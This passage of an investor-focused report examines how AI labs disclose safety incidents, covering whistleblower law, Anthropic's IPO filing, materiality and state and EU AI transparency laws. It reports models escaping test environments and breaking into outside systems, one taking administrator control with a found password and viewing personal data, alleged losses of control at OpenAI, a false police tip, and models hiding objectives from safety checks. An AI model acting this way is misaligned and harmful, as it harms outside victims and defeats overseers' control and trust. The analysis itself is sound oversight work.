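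| Hugging Face break-in | July 2026 | First signs in late May; connection made on 20 July | 16 July (break-in); 21 July (OpenAI's role) | About eight weeks from the first signs; one day from the connection | Outside victim, then company statement |
| Anthropic's three incidents | From April 2026 | By 24 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 | Six days | Company statement |
| Coxon's resignation | 8 September 2026 | Not known | 8 September 2026 | Not known | Departing staff |
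| OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers | By 1 October 2026 | At once | 1 October 2026 | A few days at most | Press |
| OpenAI's 80 or more losses of control (alleged) | Not known | Not known | 16 November 2026 | Not known | Regulator |

Journalists mostly broke the stories that OpenAI had kept quiet, so their cases were bound to have longer delays. The difference is not evidence that the press is slower than company statements. The table also leaves out cases that never became public, which may be the ones most like the example incident.

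Each channel has a weakness. A company statement can only cover what the company has found, and the company chooses the wording. Newspapers often rely on anonymous sources whom an investor cannot question. Departing staff can explain a disagreement more easily than they can prove a fact, particularly if they cannot take documents with them. An outside victim doesn't need the lab's permission to speak, but it may not notice the attack or know who was behind it. When Hugging Face announced its break-in, it did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A regulator can demand documents, but California's lawsuit came four months after the break-in, and the state says it still lacks most of what it requested.

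### What whistleblower law protects

Much of what investors know about disputes inside OpenAI comes from people who left or were dismissed. US law gives these people some protection for reporting to the right official but very little for telling an investor.

The main federal law for this purpose is the Dodd–Frank Act of 2010. A person who gives the SEC original information about a breach of securities law can receive 10% to 30% of the money collected if the penalties exceed $1 million. Companies, including private ones, may not use confidentiality agreements to block such reports. The 2024 complaint accused OpenAI of breaking this ban. The Act also bars employers from retaliating, but the Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that this protection covers only people who have reported to the SEC, so a researcher who tells only a manager does not qualify.

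The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 also protects people who complain internally, but mainly at companies with publicly traded securities. Anthropic's staff therefore gained this protection when the company listed in November, while OpenAI's staff generally still lack it. Both Acts mainly cover fraud on investors. If a lab cuts a safety test short and says nothing misleading about it, an employee who objects may have no breach of securities law to report.

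This was the main complaint in an open letter by current and former AI lab employees in June 2024. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal conduct, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. A California law that took effect in January 2026 fills part of the gap by protecting employees responsible for managing the most serious safety risks. They are protected if they tell the state's attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. But the law counts a single incident as a catastrophe only if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, so the example incident would probably not qualify. An employee could still be protected for reporting that the lab had broken this law, for example by hiding an incident it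 had to report.

None of these laws gives employees a general right to brief shareholders or journalists. In 2011 a federal appeals court ruled against two Boeing auditors who had lost their jobs after talking to a newspaper, because Sarbanes–Oxley did not cover leaks to the press. An investor who asks a researcher for confidential test records could therefore get that person fired, and might also be sued.

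Investors can ask the lab for its standard exit agreement and check that it lets former staff criticise the company and talk to regulators. They can also ask how many safety concerns employees raised through internal channels last year and what the lab did about them. It would be worrying if a lab with thousands of employees reported none.

### Warning signs and hindsight

Signs of trouble at OpenAI are easy to find in hindsight. In 2023 the company promised 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems. It dissolved the team in May 2024 after both leaders left, and one of them, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI also dissolved its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026, according to The Next Web. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune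 (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research on AI risks.

In July 2024 OpenAI removed the head of its Preparedness team, which dealt with catastrophic risks, without announcing it publicly, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had split up the same team. In a statement to The Next Web, OpenAI denied disbanding the team (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026).

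These signs would not have predicted the Hugging Face break-in. Fast-growing companies reorganise often, and Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes similar cycles at Meta and Google, in which executives lose interest in a safety team, its members speak out and the company dissolves the team in a reorganisation. The break-in involved failures to isolate a test and to act on alerts, and the teams that OpenAI closed did not mainly work on either. Anthropic was not known for closing safety teams, but its models also broke into outside systems. The closures were better evidence of OpenAI's priorities, especially the closure of a team to which it had made a measurable promise.

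A fund that sold at the first warning would also have missed a large gain, even if it was right about OpenAI's safety culture. When OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team, investors had recently valued the company at about $86 billion, compared with $1.25 trillion in the current round.

OpenAI's on-call staff had far better information than investors, but they misread the June alert and let the test continue. The company says that some of the early signals look like reasons to have acted sooner only in hindsight. An investor who had received the same alert would probably have done no better.

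Investors had their best opportunity on 16 July, when Hugging Face announced that an unidentified AI agent had attacked it. Any shareholder could then have asked every lab whether it had searched the records of its past tests for break-ins. Anthropic found all three of its incidents within a day of starting to look. Asking whether the agent belonged to the lab would have been less useful, because a lab that had not looked would have answered no, as Anthropic would have if asked about its own tests in May.

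## Reading a lab's prospectus and public filings

A lab that sells shares to the public has to publish a prospectus, which describes the company and the risks of buying its shares. The prospectus is the main part of the registration statement that the company files with the SEC. Anyone can read it for free, and the company can owe buyers a lot of money if it is misleading. Anthropic published the first public version of its registration statement on 26 October 2026, so investors can now see what a stand-alone AI lab tells the market about safety under legal disclosure requirements.

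### What a private lab may not tell investors

OpenAI can raise money without a prospectus if it sells its shares privately, mostly to professional or wealthy investors. It still has to obey SEC Rule 10b-5, which bans fraud in the sale of any company's shares. The rule covers false statements of material fact and half-truths that mislead by leaving out something material. This is why the SEC could look into whether OpenAI had misled its investors in 2023. In 2018, the SEC used its antifraud powers to accuse Theranos, a blood-testing company that never listed its shares on an exchange, of raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology.

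Saying nothing is usually legal. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the US Supreme Court ruled that an omission violates the rule's ban on misleading statements only if it makes something the company did say misleading. OpenAI could therefore raise funding without mentioning the example incident, but an executive who knew about it could not legally tell investors that no model had ever left its test environment.

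Even then, an investor who sued would have to prove that the misstated fact was material, that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Private share sales often include a clause in which the buyer agrees to rely only on the written contract. An investor who has signed one may be unable to sue over what an executive said in a meeting, which is another reason to get important answers into the warranties.

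### What changes when a lab lists

In a registration statement, the company has to describe its business, finances, management and important lawsuits, and list the main risks of owning its shares, called risk factors. SEC staff review drafts and ask for changes, but they do not check whether the company's statements are true. The front page of Anthropic's filing carries the standard notice that no regulator has judged its accuracy.

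Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives buyers a much stronger claim than Rule 10b-5 does, because the company is liable for a material misstatement in the registration statement even if it made an honest mistake. Suppose someone paid $83 for a share in Anthropic's offering, and the price fell to $60 when news came out of a serious incident that the filing should have described. The buyer could claim up to $23, unless Anthropic showed that something else caused the fall. Someone who bought a share from the offering for $97 on the stock exchange could also claim no more than $23, because anything paid above the offering price doesn't count toward the loss. Buyers also have to show that their shares came from the registered offering, which gets harder as staff and early investors sell theirs.

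Directors, the executives who sign the filing and the banks that sell the shares are liable too, unless they can show that they investigated properly. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) counts 22 banks on the cover of Anthropic's filing. Each had a reason to ask about safety incidents before the sale and could demand documents that a small shareholder will never see.

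After the listing, the company has to keep reporting.

| Filing | When | What it can reveal about safety |
|---|---|---|
| Annual report (Form 10-K) | Once a year; Anthropic's first should arrive by the end of March 2027 | A full set of risk factors, important lawsuits, and how the company manages cybersecurity |
| Quarterly report (Form 10-Q) | After each of the first three quarters of the year | Material changes to the risk factors, and new lawsuits |
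| Event report (Form 8-K) | Usually within four business days of certain events | A material cyberattack on the company, or the departure of a director or top executive |
| Proxy statement | Before the annual meeting | Who is standing for the board, and whether executives' pay depends on safety |

None of these forms requires test results or a list of near misses. A lab usually doesn't have to file an event report when the head of a safety team leaves, because the rule on departures covers only directors and a few of the most senior executives.

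A listed lab also has to be more careful about what it says outside its filings, because a misleading claim in a system card or blog post can lead to a fraud suit if it affects the share price.

### What Anthropic told buyers

CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* puts the October filing at 335 pages. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, cites a press count that puts the risk factors at 69,800 words, about 30% of the filing. This length is poor evidence of candour. The SEC's rules discourage generic risk factors, but companies have a strong reason to include them, because a shareholder who was warned of a risk will find it harder to sue over it.

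Anthropic acknowledges concerns, including among its own staff, that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also warns that AI systems might take harmful actions at scale without human intervention, because people specify the systems' goals incorrectly or because the systems try to preserve themselves.

The passages on model misbehaviour are more specific. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) describes the most useful one, which concerns the company's reliance on its own models. Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, could therefore undermine the safety research meant to detect it. Anthropic adds that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques,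 for example by hiding their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment may decline. Investors have reason, then, to be cautious about relying on its test results.

Anthropic also describes past incidents. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing flags legal risks as Claude advisor offering expands*, reports that four models got out of their test environments and reached real computer systems, in sessions lasting between 10 and 34 hours. An error in tests with an outside partner had left the environments connected to the internet. In one case, a model that could not finish its task found a stored password and used it to take administrator control of another organisation's system. It then collected more login details, changed settings and viewed one person's personal data. Anthropic says it notified everyone affected and found no sign that the models had tried to evade human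 oversight. It has since suspended some cybersecurity tests of unreleased models.

Almazora calls these failures previously undisclosed, but they seem to overlap with the three break-ins that Anthropic announced in July and also blamed on a misconfigured test environment. The July announcement covered three models, so at least one of the four may be new. Buyers who had followed the news would already have known that such break-ins had happened, but would have learned some details from the filing.

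Anthropic also discloses in the filing that it delayed pretraining its next leading model for more than a month while it improved its protection against theft. It warns that similar pauses could delay revenue and let competitors pull ahead.

### Regulators, the trust and the blacked-out exhibits

The FTC, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, began an inquiry into AI labs in the summer of 2026. In mid-October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Anthropic discloses in its filing that in October the FTC sent it a civil investigative demand, which is a compulsory request for information. Almazora lists the subjects as consumer protection, privacy, data protection, and product safety and security. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives,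 as Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. A demand is neither an accusation nor proof that Anthropic broke any law. OpenAI's investors had no prospectus to read, so many of them may have first heard of its subpoena from the press.

*Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the other disputes with Washington that Anthropic lists. The Pentagon has labelled the company a supply-chain risk, export controls might return, and its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could draw scrutiny from competition regulators. Anthropic also warns that its views on safety could bring it harsher treatment than its rivals get, so investors who want the company to speak up about danger can see that it counts doing so as a business risk.

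The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors, takes up much of the front page. Its trustees are supposed to have expertise in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* notes Anthropic's warning that its structure may make it hard for voting shareholders to replace directors and managers. Mowshowitz reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Investors can check his reading against the trust agreement, which is among the exhibits.

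Anthropic's redactions in the exhibits appear to be mostly commercial. Rijo mentions the price of chips, the revenue targets that Google's funding depends on, the computing capacity tied to Amazon's funding, and several prices at which debt converts into shares. An investor would therefore learn little about safety from seeing the redacted text. The exhibits Rijo describes are charters, contracts and agreements about control, and a lab does not have to attach its test records or incident reports.

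### Comparing the drafts

A company revises its registration statement before the sale, and the revisions can be more informative than the text. Anthropic submitted its first draft to the SEC confidentially on 1 June. SEC procedures require a company to publish its confidential drafts at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Almazora notes that the risk factors in the October version were longer than those in a confidential version Reuters had seen. Readers can compare the June draft with the October filing to see what Anthropic added after it discovered the break-ins in July.

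The first amendment followed on 2 November. Most of it updated the accounts, but Rijo found an important sentence that wasn't in the October version, about the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety framework. The company now expected that it might "imminently" meet the policy's definition of dramatically faster progress caused by AI, which would trigger extra safety rules.

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 17 November, gave a price range of $70 to $78. The next day, the SEC declared the registration statement effective, and Anthropic (2026) set the price at $83. On 20 November, Anthropic (2026) announced that the banks had used their option to buy more shares, bringing the total sold to 1.127 billion, or about $93.5 billion. The final prospectus is the version to keep, because buyers who sue will have to show what was wrong with the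 registration statement as it stood when it took effect.

### Separating information from boilerplate

Three questions help an investor decide which parts of 93 pages of warnings to read most carefully. Does the passage contain a fact, a number or a date? Would it be different if a rival had written it? Does it describe something that has already happened as only a possibility?

| Passage in Anthropic's filings | Fact, number or date? | Different for a rival? | Past event presented as a possibility? |
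|---|---|---|---|
| It delayed a training run by more than a month to improve security | Yes | Yes | No |
| Four models reached real systems in sessions of 10 to 34 hours | Yes | Yes | No |
| It may soon meet a threshold in its safety framework | A rough date | Yes | No |
| The FTC sent it a demand in October | Yes | Not for OpenAI, which the FTC also subpoenaed | No |
| People have got around its safeguards and may do so again | A fact, but no number | Probably not | No |
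| Insurers may be unable to cover a catastrophe | No | No | No |
| Models might operate outside the company's intended controls | No | No | Yes, if read alone |

A passage that fails the first two questions can still be true and important. For example, investors should know that every lab's insurers might struggle to pay for a catastrophe, but this does not help them choose between labs.

Anthropic writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). This is a good model of how to describe a past failure, because it makes clear that the problem has already occurred. Anthropic doesn't say there how often it happens or how much harm it did, so an investor could ask about that at the next results call.

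The last row of the table shows why it is risky to judge a sentence by itself. By October, models had already operated outside Anthropic's intended controls, but Anthropic describes those incidents elsewhere in the same document. To find such links, a reader can list the incidents already in the news and search the filing for each. One to include is a false tip in a homicide investigation, which Philadelphia police say an Anthropic model submitted.

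### Warning of something that has already happened

US courts have ruled several times on companies that described a past event as a mere possibility. The closest case to the example incident concerns Google. In March 2018 its staff found and fixed a bug that had exposed the private data of users of its social network, Google+, for about three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. The public learned of the bug only in October, from the *Wall Street Journal*.

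In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let the shareholders' suit go ahead, rejecting Alphabet's argument that it had no duty to report a bug it had already fixed. The court reasoned that Google's business depends on users' trust, so the bug still mattered to investors after it was fixed. Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further in a case about Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had done so. The company argued that the warning was about harm to its business, and that this harm had not yet happened. Two of the three judges held that the warning could still mislead investors. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal but dismissed it in November 2024 without deciding the question.

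Other courts are more lenient. In 2015 the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee, treated risk factors as warnings about the future and said investors should not expect them to describe present problems. But Anthropic and OpenAI are both based in California, where the Ninth Circuit's decisions apply. In 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, partly for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when it knew that hackers had already broken into its systems.

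These rulings give a lab's lawyers a good reason to write "have been" instead of "could be", but they do not oblige the lab to report every past incident. A lab can often stay within the law by leaving out the warning or by concluding that the incident was not material.

### Whether Anthropic played down the danger

Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats aligning its models mostly as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks the company wants to sound as if it has a great mission, but also as much like a normal business as possible. The sentence on catastrophic risk supports his complaint about tone. Anthropic begins it with "Concerns have been raised" and attributes the concerns to people inside and outside the company, but does not say whether it shares them as a company.

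Anthropic's leaders have been blunter elsewhere. Nolan recalls that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In September, Evan Hubinger backed a departing colleague's warning and added that the company did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. The State of AI argued at the time that such talk had carried few consequences for Anthropic, but that its officers and directors would soon have to sign a document describing the risk. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the same problem for the lawyers, who had to describe the end of civilisation as a risk factor.

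The best defence of leaving out the exact probability that AI kills everyone is that a prospectus exists to help people decide whether to buy shares. That probability hardly affects what a share is worth, because if everyone died, no shareholder would have been better off buying something else. This defence does not extend to smaller disasters. If an accident killed thousands of people and led governments to shut the company down, surviving shareholders would lose their investment. Buyers could have used more than general warnings about this risk, such as an explanation of what Anthropic would do if a test showed that its next model was dangerous and a rival was about to release a similar one.

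Mowshowitz also finds that the company's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), published on the day Anthropic set its share price, endorses a statement accusing the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. For an investor, the charge is more that the plan conflicts with Anthropic's reputation for safety than that Anthropic hid it.

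Chakravorti objects that the filing covers the harm AI could do to Anthropic but not the harm it could do to everyone else. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks, compiled with the charity Oxfam, and compared it with the prospectus. Anthropic mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. Chakravorti wants the company to file a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", explaining who checks the AI's work and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it.

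Chakravorti accepts that a prospectus was never meant to do that job. Delaware law already requires Anthropic, as a public benefit corporation, to report at least every two years on how it has served the people it affects. Chakravorti finds that its reports so far describe effort more than results. Investors have some interest in better reports, because harm to outsiders can lead to lawsuits and new laws that hurt shareholders.

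### SpaceX's filing on xAI

Investors in xAI have to look for information about its safety practice in the filings of SpaceX, which also launches rockets and sells satellite internet. A company judges what is material by the size of the whole group. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, the deal valued xAI at $250 billion and the rest of the group at $1 trillion. An incident that took 10% off xAI's value would have taken only 2% off the group's. Anthropic would find it much harder to call a 10% loss in its own value immaterial.

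The third question in the method above is useful here because xAI's troubles were public before SpaceX listed. In January 2026, regulators in Britain, the European Union and California opened investigations after Grok, xAI's chatbot, made sexualised images of real people. A buyer would learn nothing new from a warning in SpaceX's prospectus that Grok *might* produce unlawful images. The useful details are the names of the regulators, the possible fines and what xAI changed. The same applies to Alphabet's annual reports, in which Google DeepMind is an even smaller part of the whole.

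### Proposals for disclosure rules on AI

Anthropic wrote its warnings under the SEC's general rule on risk factors. In December 2025 the SEC's Investor Advisory Committee, whose advice is not binding, recommended guidance specific to AI. Companies would define "AI", explain how their boards oversee it, and report any material effects it has on their operations and customers. Paul Atkins, the SEC's chair, was sceptical of writing detailed rules for each new technology and argued that the existing rules, which rest on materiality, are adequate.

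The recommendation would not help much with the labs anyway, because it was aimed at ordinary companies that use AI, and a lab could satisfy it without mentioning any incidents. A rule requiring labs to report certain events, whether or not they were material, would be more useful. US mining companies already have to report serious safety violations in this way. The main difficulty would be defining the events, as with the draft contract clause.

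### Whether the example incident is material

Suppose the lab in the example incident is already listed when its model enters another company's computers.

The four-day deadline for reporting cyberattacks probably does not apply to the lab. The SEC defines a cybersecurity incident as one that endangers the reporting company's own systems or the information on them, and this break-in affected someone else's systems. The victim might have to file a report if it is a listed company and the break-in is material to it, but it may not have noticed the break-in.

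That leaves the Supreme Court's general test of materiality, which is whether a reasonable investor would very likely consider a fact important. For an uncertain event, the Court weighs both how likely it is and how large it would be. *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the offering valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. Suppose a lab of that size had a 1% chance of a disaster that would cost it a tenth of its value, and the break-in raised that chance to 2%. The expected loss would rise by $1.5 billion, or about 8 cents on an $83 share, which a lawyer could reasonably call immaterial.

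An investor who cannot tell careful labs from careless ones might reach a different answer from the lawyer, by considering what the incident reveals about the lab as well as what it might cost. In the earlier lemons example, careful labs were worth 100 and careless ones 70, and such an incident was three times as likely at a careless lab. Hearing of one should cut the chance that this lab is careful from 50% to 25%, and the price from 85 to 77.50, a fall of almost 9%, which is clearly material.

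The market's behaviour in November supports the lawyer's position. Anthropic's prospectus described worse break-ins than this one, and buyers still paid more than the expected price. They might have paid even more without the break-ins, but a lab that wanted to keep quiet could cite Anthropic's first day of trading as evidence that investors did not much care.

The lab would therefore probably not file anything that week. If it were about to sell shares, its banks would press it to mention the incident in the prospectus, because the banks could be liable if it were left out. Otherwise the news might surface months later as a small change in the annual report, from "our models could gain access to outside systems" to "our models have gained access". An investor who compared the report with last year's line by line could spot the change and ask the company what happened.

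## Using the reports that AI transparency laws require

Securities law would probably not require a listed lab to disclose the example incident. AI transparency laws address danger to the public rather than share prices, and they cover private labs such as OpenAI as well as listed ones. According to Bengio and colleagues, most risk management at AI labs was still voluntary in February 2026, but a few jurisdictions had begun to require parts of it by law. The most important of these for investors in the leading labs are California, New York and the European Union.

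### What each law requires

California's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53; California Legislature, 2025) in September 2025. It covers developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Most of the duties that matter to investors apply only to developers with more than $500 million of revenue in the previous calendar year. Affiliates' revenue counts toward that threshold, so low revenue of its own would not exempt xAI while SpaceX owns it.

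New York passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in 2025 and has since rewritten it. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The rewrite, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), copies California's main definitions almost word for word. It could help investors more than California's law, because it requires a lab's safety framework to describe "in detail" how the lab "handles" subjects such as testing and security, whereas California requires a description of how the lab "approaches" them. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no lab has had to comply with it yet.

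The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on providers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The strictest apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. A voluntary code of practice gives the details of how to comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. A lab that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

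| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and code) | What an investor can read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs covered | Over 10²⁶ operations; for most duties, also over $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model has some connection with New York | Over 10²⁵ operations, if the model is on the EU market | New York will publish a list of large labs that have registered |
| What labs publish | A safety framework, reviewed yearly; with each new model, a summary of risk assessments, their results and outside testers' role | The same | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce the risk | All of it, apart from what the lab blacks out |
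| What goes only to officials | Incident reports; regular summaries of catastrophic risk from internal use | The same | The full framework, full model reports and incident reports | Anonymised yearly totals, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing, unless the lab or an official announces it |
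| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Lawsuits and any fines that officials announce |
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | |

New York also requires labs to register and disclose their owners. A private lab has to name everyone who holds a stake of 5% or more, or held one in the past five years. For OpenAI, that would include Microsoft and the OpenAI Foundation. A listed lab has to name only owners of 50% or more. *Section 1422* (New York State Senate, 2026), the part of the Act on reporting, exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from the state's freedom-of-information law, but does not list ownership statements among the exemptions. An investor looking for allies among a private lab's owners could request its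 statement, although the state might find another reason to refuse.

### Whether federal law has displaced the state laws

Congress could override both state laws but had not done so by mid-November 2026. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state law.

Two drafts in Congress would have gone further. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a June House draft by Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would override state AI laws but let the federal government block unsafe models. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported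 that Congress had no consensus that month and that the president still opposed regulation. After the November elections, Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, saw more appetite for strict rules among the new members but pointed out that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

The state reports will therefore probably continue into 2027. An investor should still avoid a contract that promises only "all reports required by SB 53", because that promise could end up requiring nothing if Congress overrode the state law. It is safer to write the duty to report into the contract itself.

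### Reading OpenAI's safety documents

These laws matter most for a private lab like OpenAI, which has no prospectus for investors to read. The main document is OpenAI's safety framework, called the Preparedness Framework. If OpenAI makes an important change to it, SB 53 requires the company to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. By saving every version, an investor can compare them and find any promises that OpenAI has weakened or dropped.

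The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracked three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It set a few numerical thresholds. For example, a model could reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement if it produced a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. An investor could ask OpenAI each year how close its models are to that speed.

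Other promises in the same version of the framework had no figures. OpenAI promised safeguards that would sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, but OpenAI itself decided what was sufficient. It also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided that it publicly said it was doing so.

The other documents to read are the reports that come with each model. SB 53 lets a lab put the required summaries in its system card, so an investor may have to search a long document for them. The table below sorts some typical statements by whether an investor can compare them. The two about Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, come from Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

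| Statement | Comparable over time at one lab? | Comparable across labs? |
|---|---|---|
| A score on a public test, such as SWE-Bench Pro for coding | Yes, until models score close to the maximum | Yes, if the labs ran the test in the same way |
| A threshold of one-fifth of the time that progress took in 2024 | Yes, if OpenAI publishes its measurements | No |
| Mythos Preview made Anthropic's staff four times as productive on average | Yes, if Anthropic keeps measuring it in the same way | No, unless other labs copy the method |
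| Outside evaluators took part | Partly, if the lab gives names, dates and access | Partly |
| Anthropic used Mythos Preview widely inside the company late in its development | No | No |
| The safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk | No | No |

Labs most often publish comparable numbers about what their models can do. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all report scores on some of the same tests, although the best models may be nearing the top of the scale. A high score shows that a model is capable, and so perhaps more dangerous, but investors can learn little from it about whether the lab is careful. Statements about safeguards would be more useful for judging that, but they usually lack figures.

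An investor also has to check which document the law applies to. In December 2025 Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy SB 53, and said its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. Anthropic told buyers of its shares that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in the voluntary policy. If it reached that threshold and skipped the extra safety rules that then apply, California could not necessarily fine it for breaking the compliance framework. The state could fine Anthropic for falsely claiming to have followed those rules, because SB 53 also bans materially false statements about how a lab manages catastrophic risk.

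### Models that labs use only internally

The example incident involves a model still in private testing. SB 53 does not require a public report on such a model, because a lab must publish one only when it makes a model available to others. Giving outsiders access mainly so they can evaluate the model does not count as making it available.

California's SB 53 requires labs to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. They must do this every three months or on another reasonable schedule of their choosing. In New York, labs will need the state's agreement to use a different schedule. The EU's code requires labs to tell officials how they use a model, including whether it helps to develop or test other models. But as Charnock and colleagues point out, neither SB 53 nor the code specifies which facts about internal use a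 lab should disclose.

Their own list could serve as a questionnaire for investors. They would have labs report, for instance:

- what share of the computing power for running models internally goes to the models used for the most sensitive work, such as AI research
- whether those models typically work for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them
- what proportion of changes to the system that trains new models a human expert reviews
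- whether the lab has tried to get a model to fool its own monitoring.

The third figure would be particularly informative. If a lab's experts reviewed 80% of such changes one year and 30% the next, an investor would know that the lab was relying much more on its models to check themselves. The lab might have good reasons for this, which it should be able to explain.

Labs may object that these figures would reveal their plans to rivals. Charnock and colleagues suggest rounding or summarising the figures, delaying some of them, and giving the most sensitive details only to regulators or trusted outsiders. They concede that this would not fully protect a lab whose practices look bad. That is partly an advantage for investors, because the price of a careless lab can fall only if they can see that it is careless.

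### Enforcement and compliance in 2026

The best-documented complaints about compliance concern OpenAI. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused the company of breaking SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI had rated "High" for cyberattacks. The group read OpenAI's Preparedness Framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by any model with that rating. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant only models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Even if OpenAI is right about what it meant, an investor relying on the framework would have had the same trouble as the Midas Project in knowing what OpenAI had promised.

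OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, but the Midas Project said the company had not done so for its new Astra models, according to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026). This is an accusation, not a finding by the state. It is easier to check than the group's previous complaint because an investor can look for a missing document without technical expertise, and can ask the lab when it will appear.

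California's Attorney General has concentrated on the break-in at Hugging Face. The state announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). It was also monitoring whether the rest of the industry complied with California law. The state sued in November, and *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) alleges that OpenAI misled the public and knowingly tested advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring.

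The Attorney General also calls OpenAI a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit*, 2026). Public nuisance claims long predate SB 53. They let a state ask a court to order a company to stop endangering people, and SB 53's limit of $1 million per violation does not apply to them. SB 53 does not rule out such claims, because its duties add to those in other laws.

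Investors learned more from this lawsuit than they could have from incident reports. If OpenAI had filed SB 53 reports on its alleged 80 or more losses of control, those reports would have been confidential.

No official count of incidents exists yet. California's first anonymised report is due to go to the governor and legislature from January 2027. It may well show few or no incidents for 2026, even though models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into real systems during tests that year. A low number would not be evidence that the labs had a safe year.

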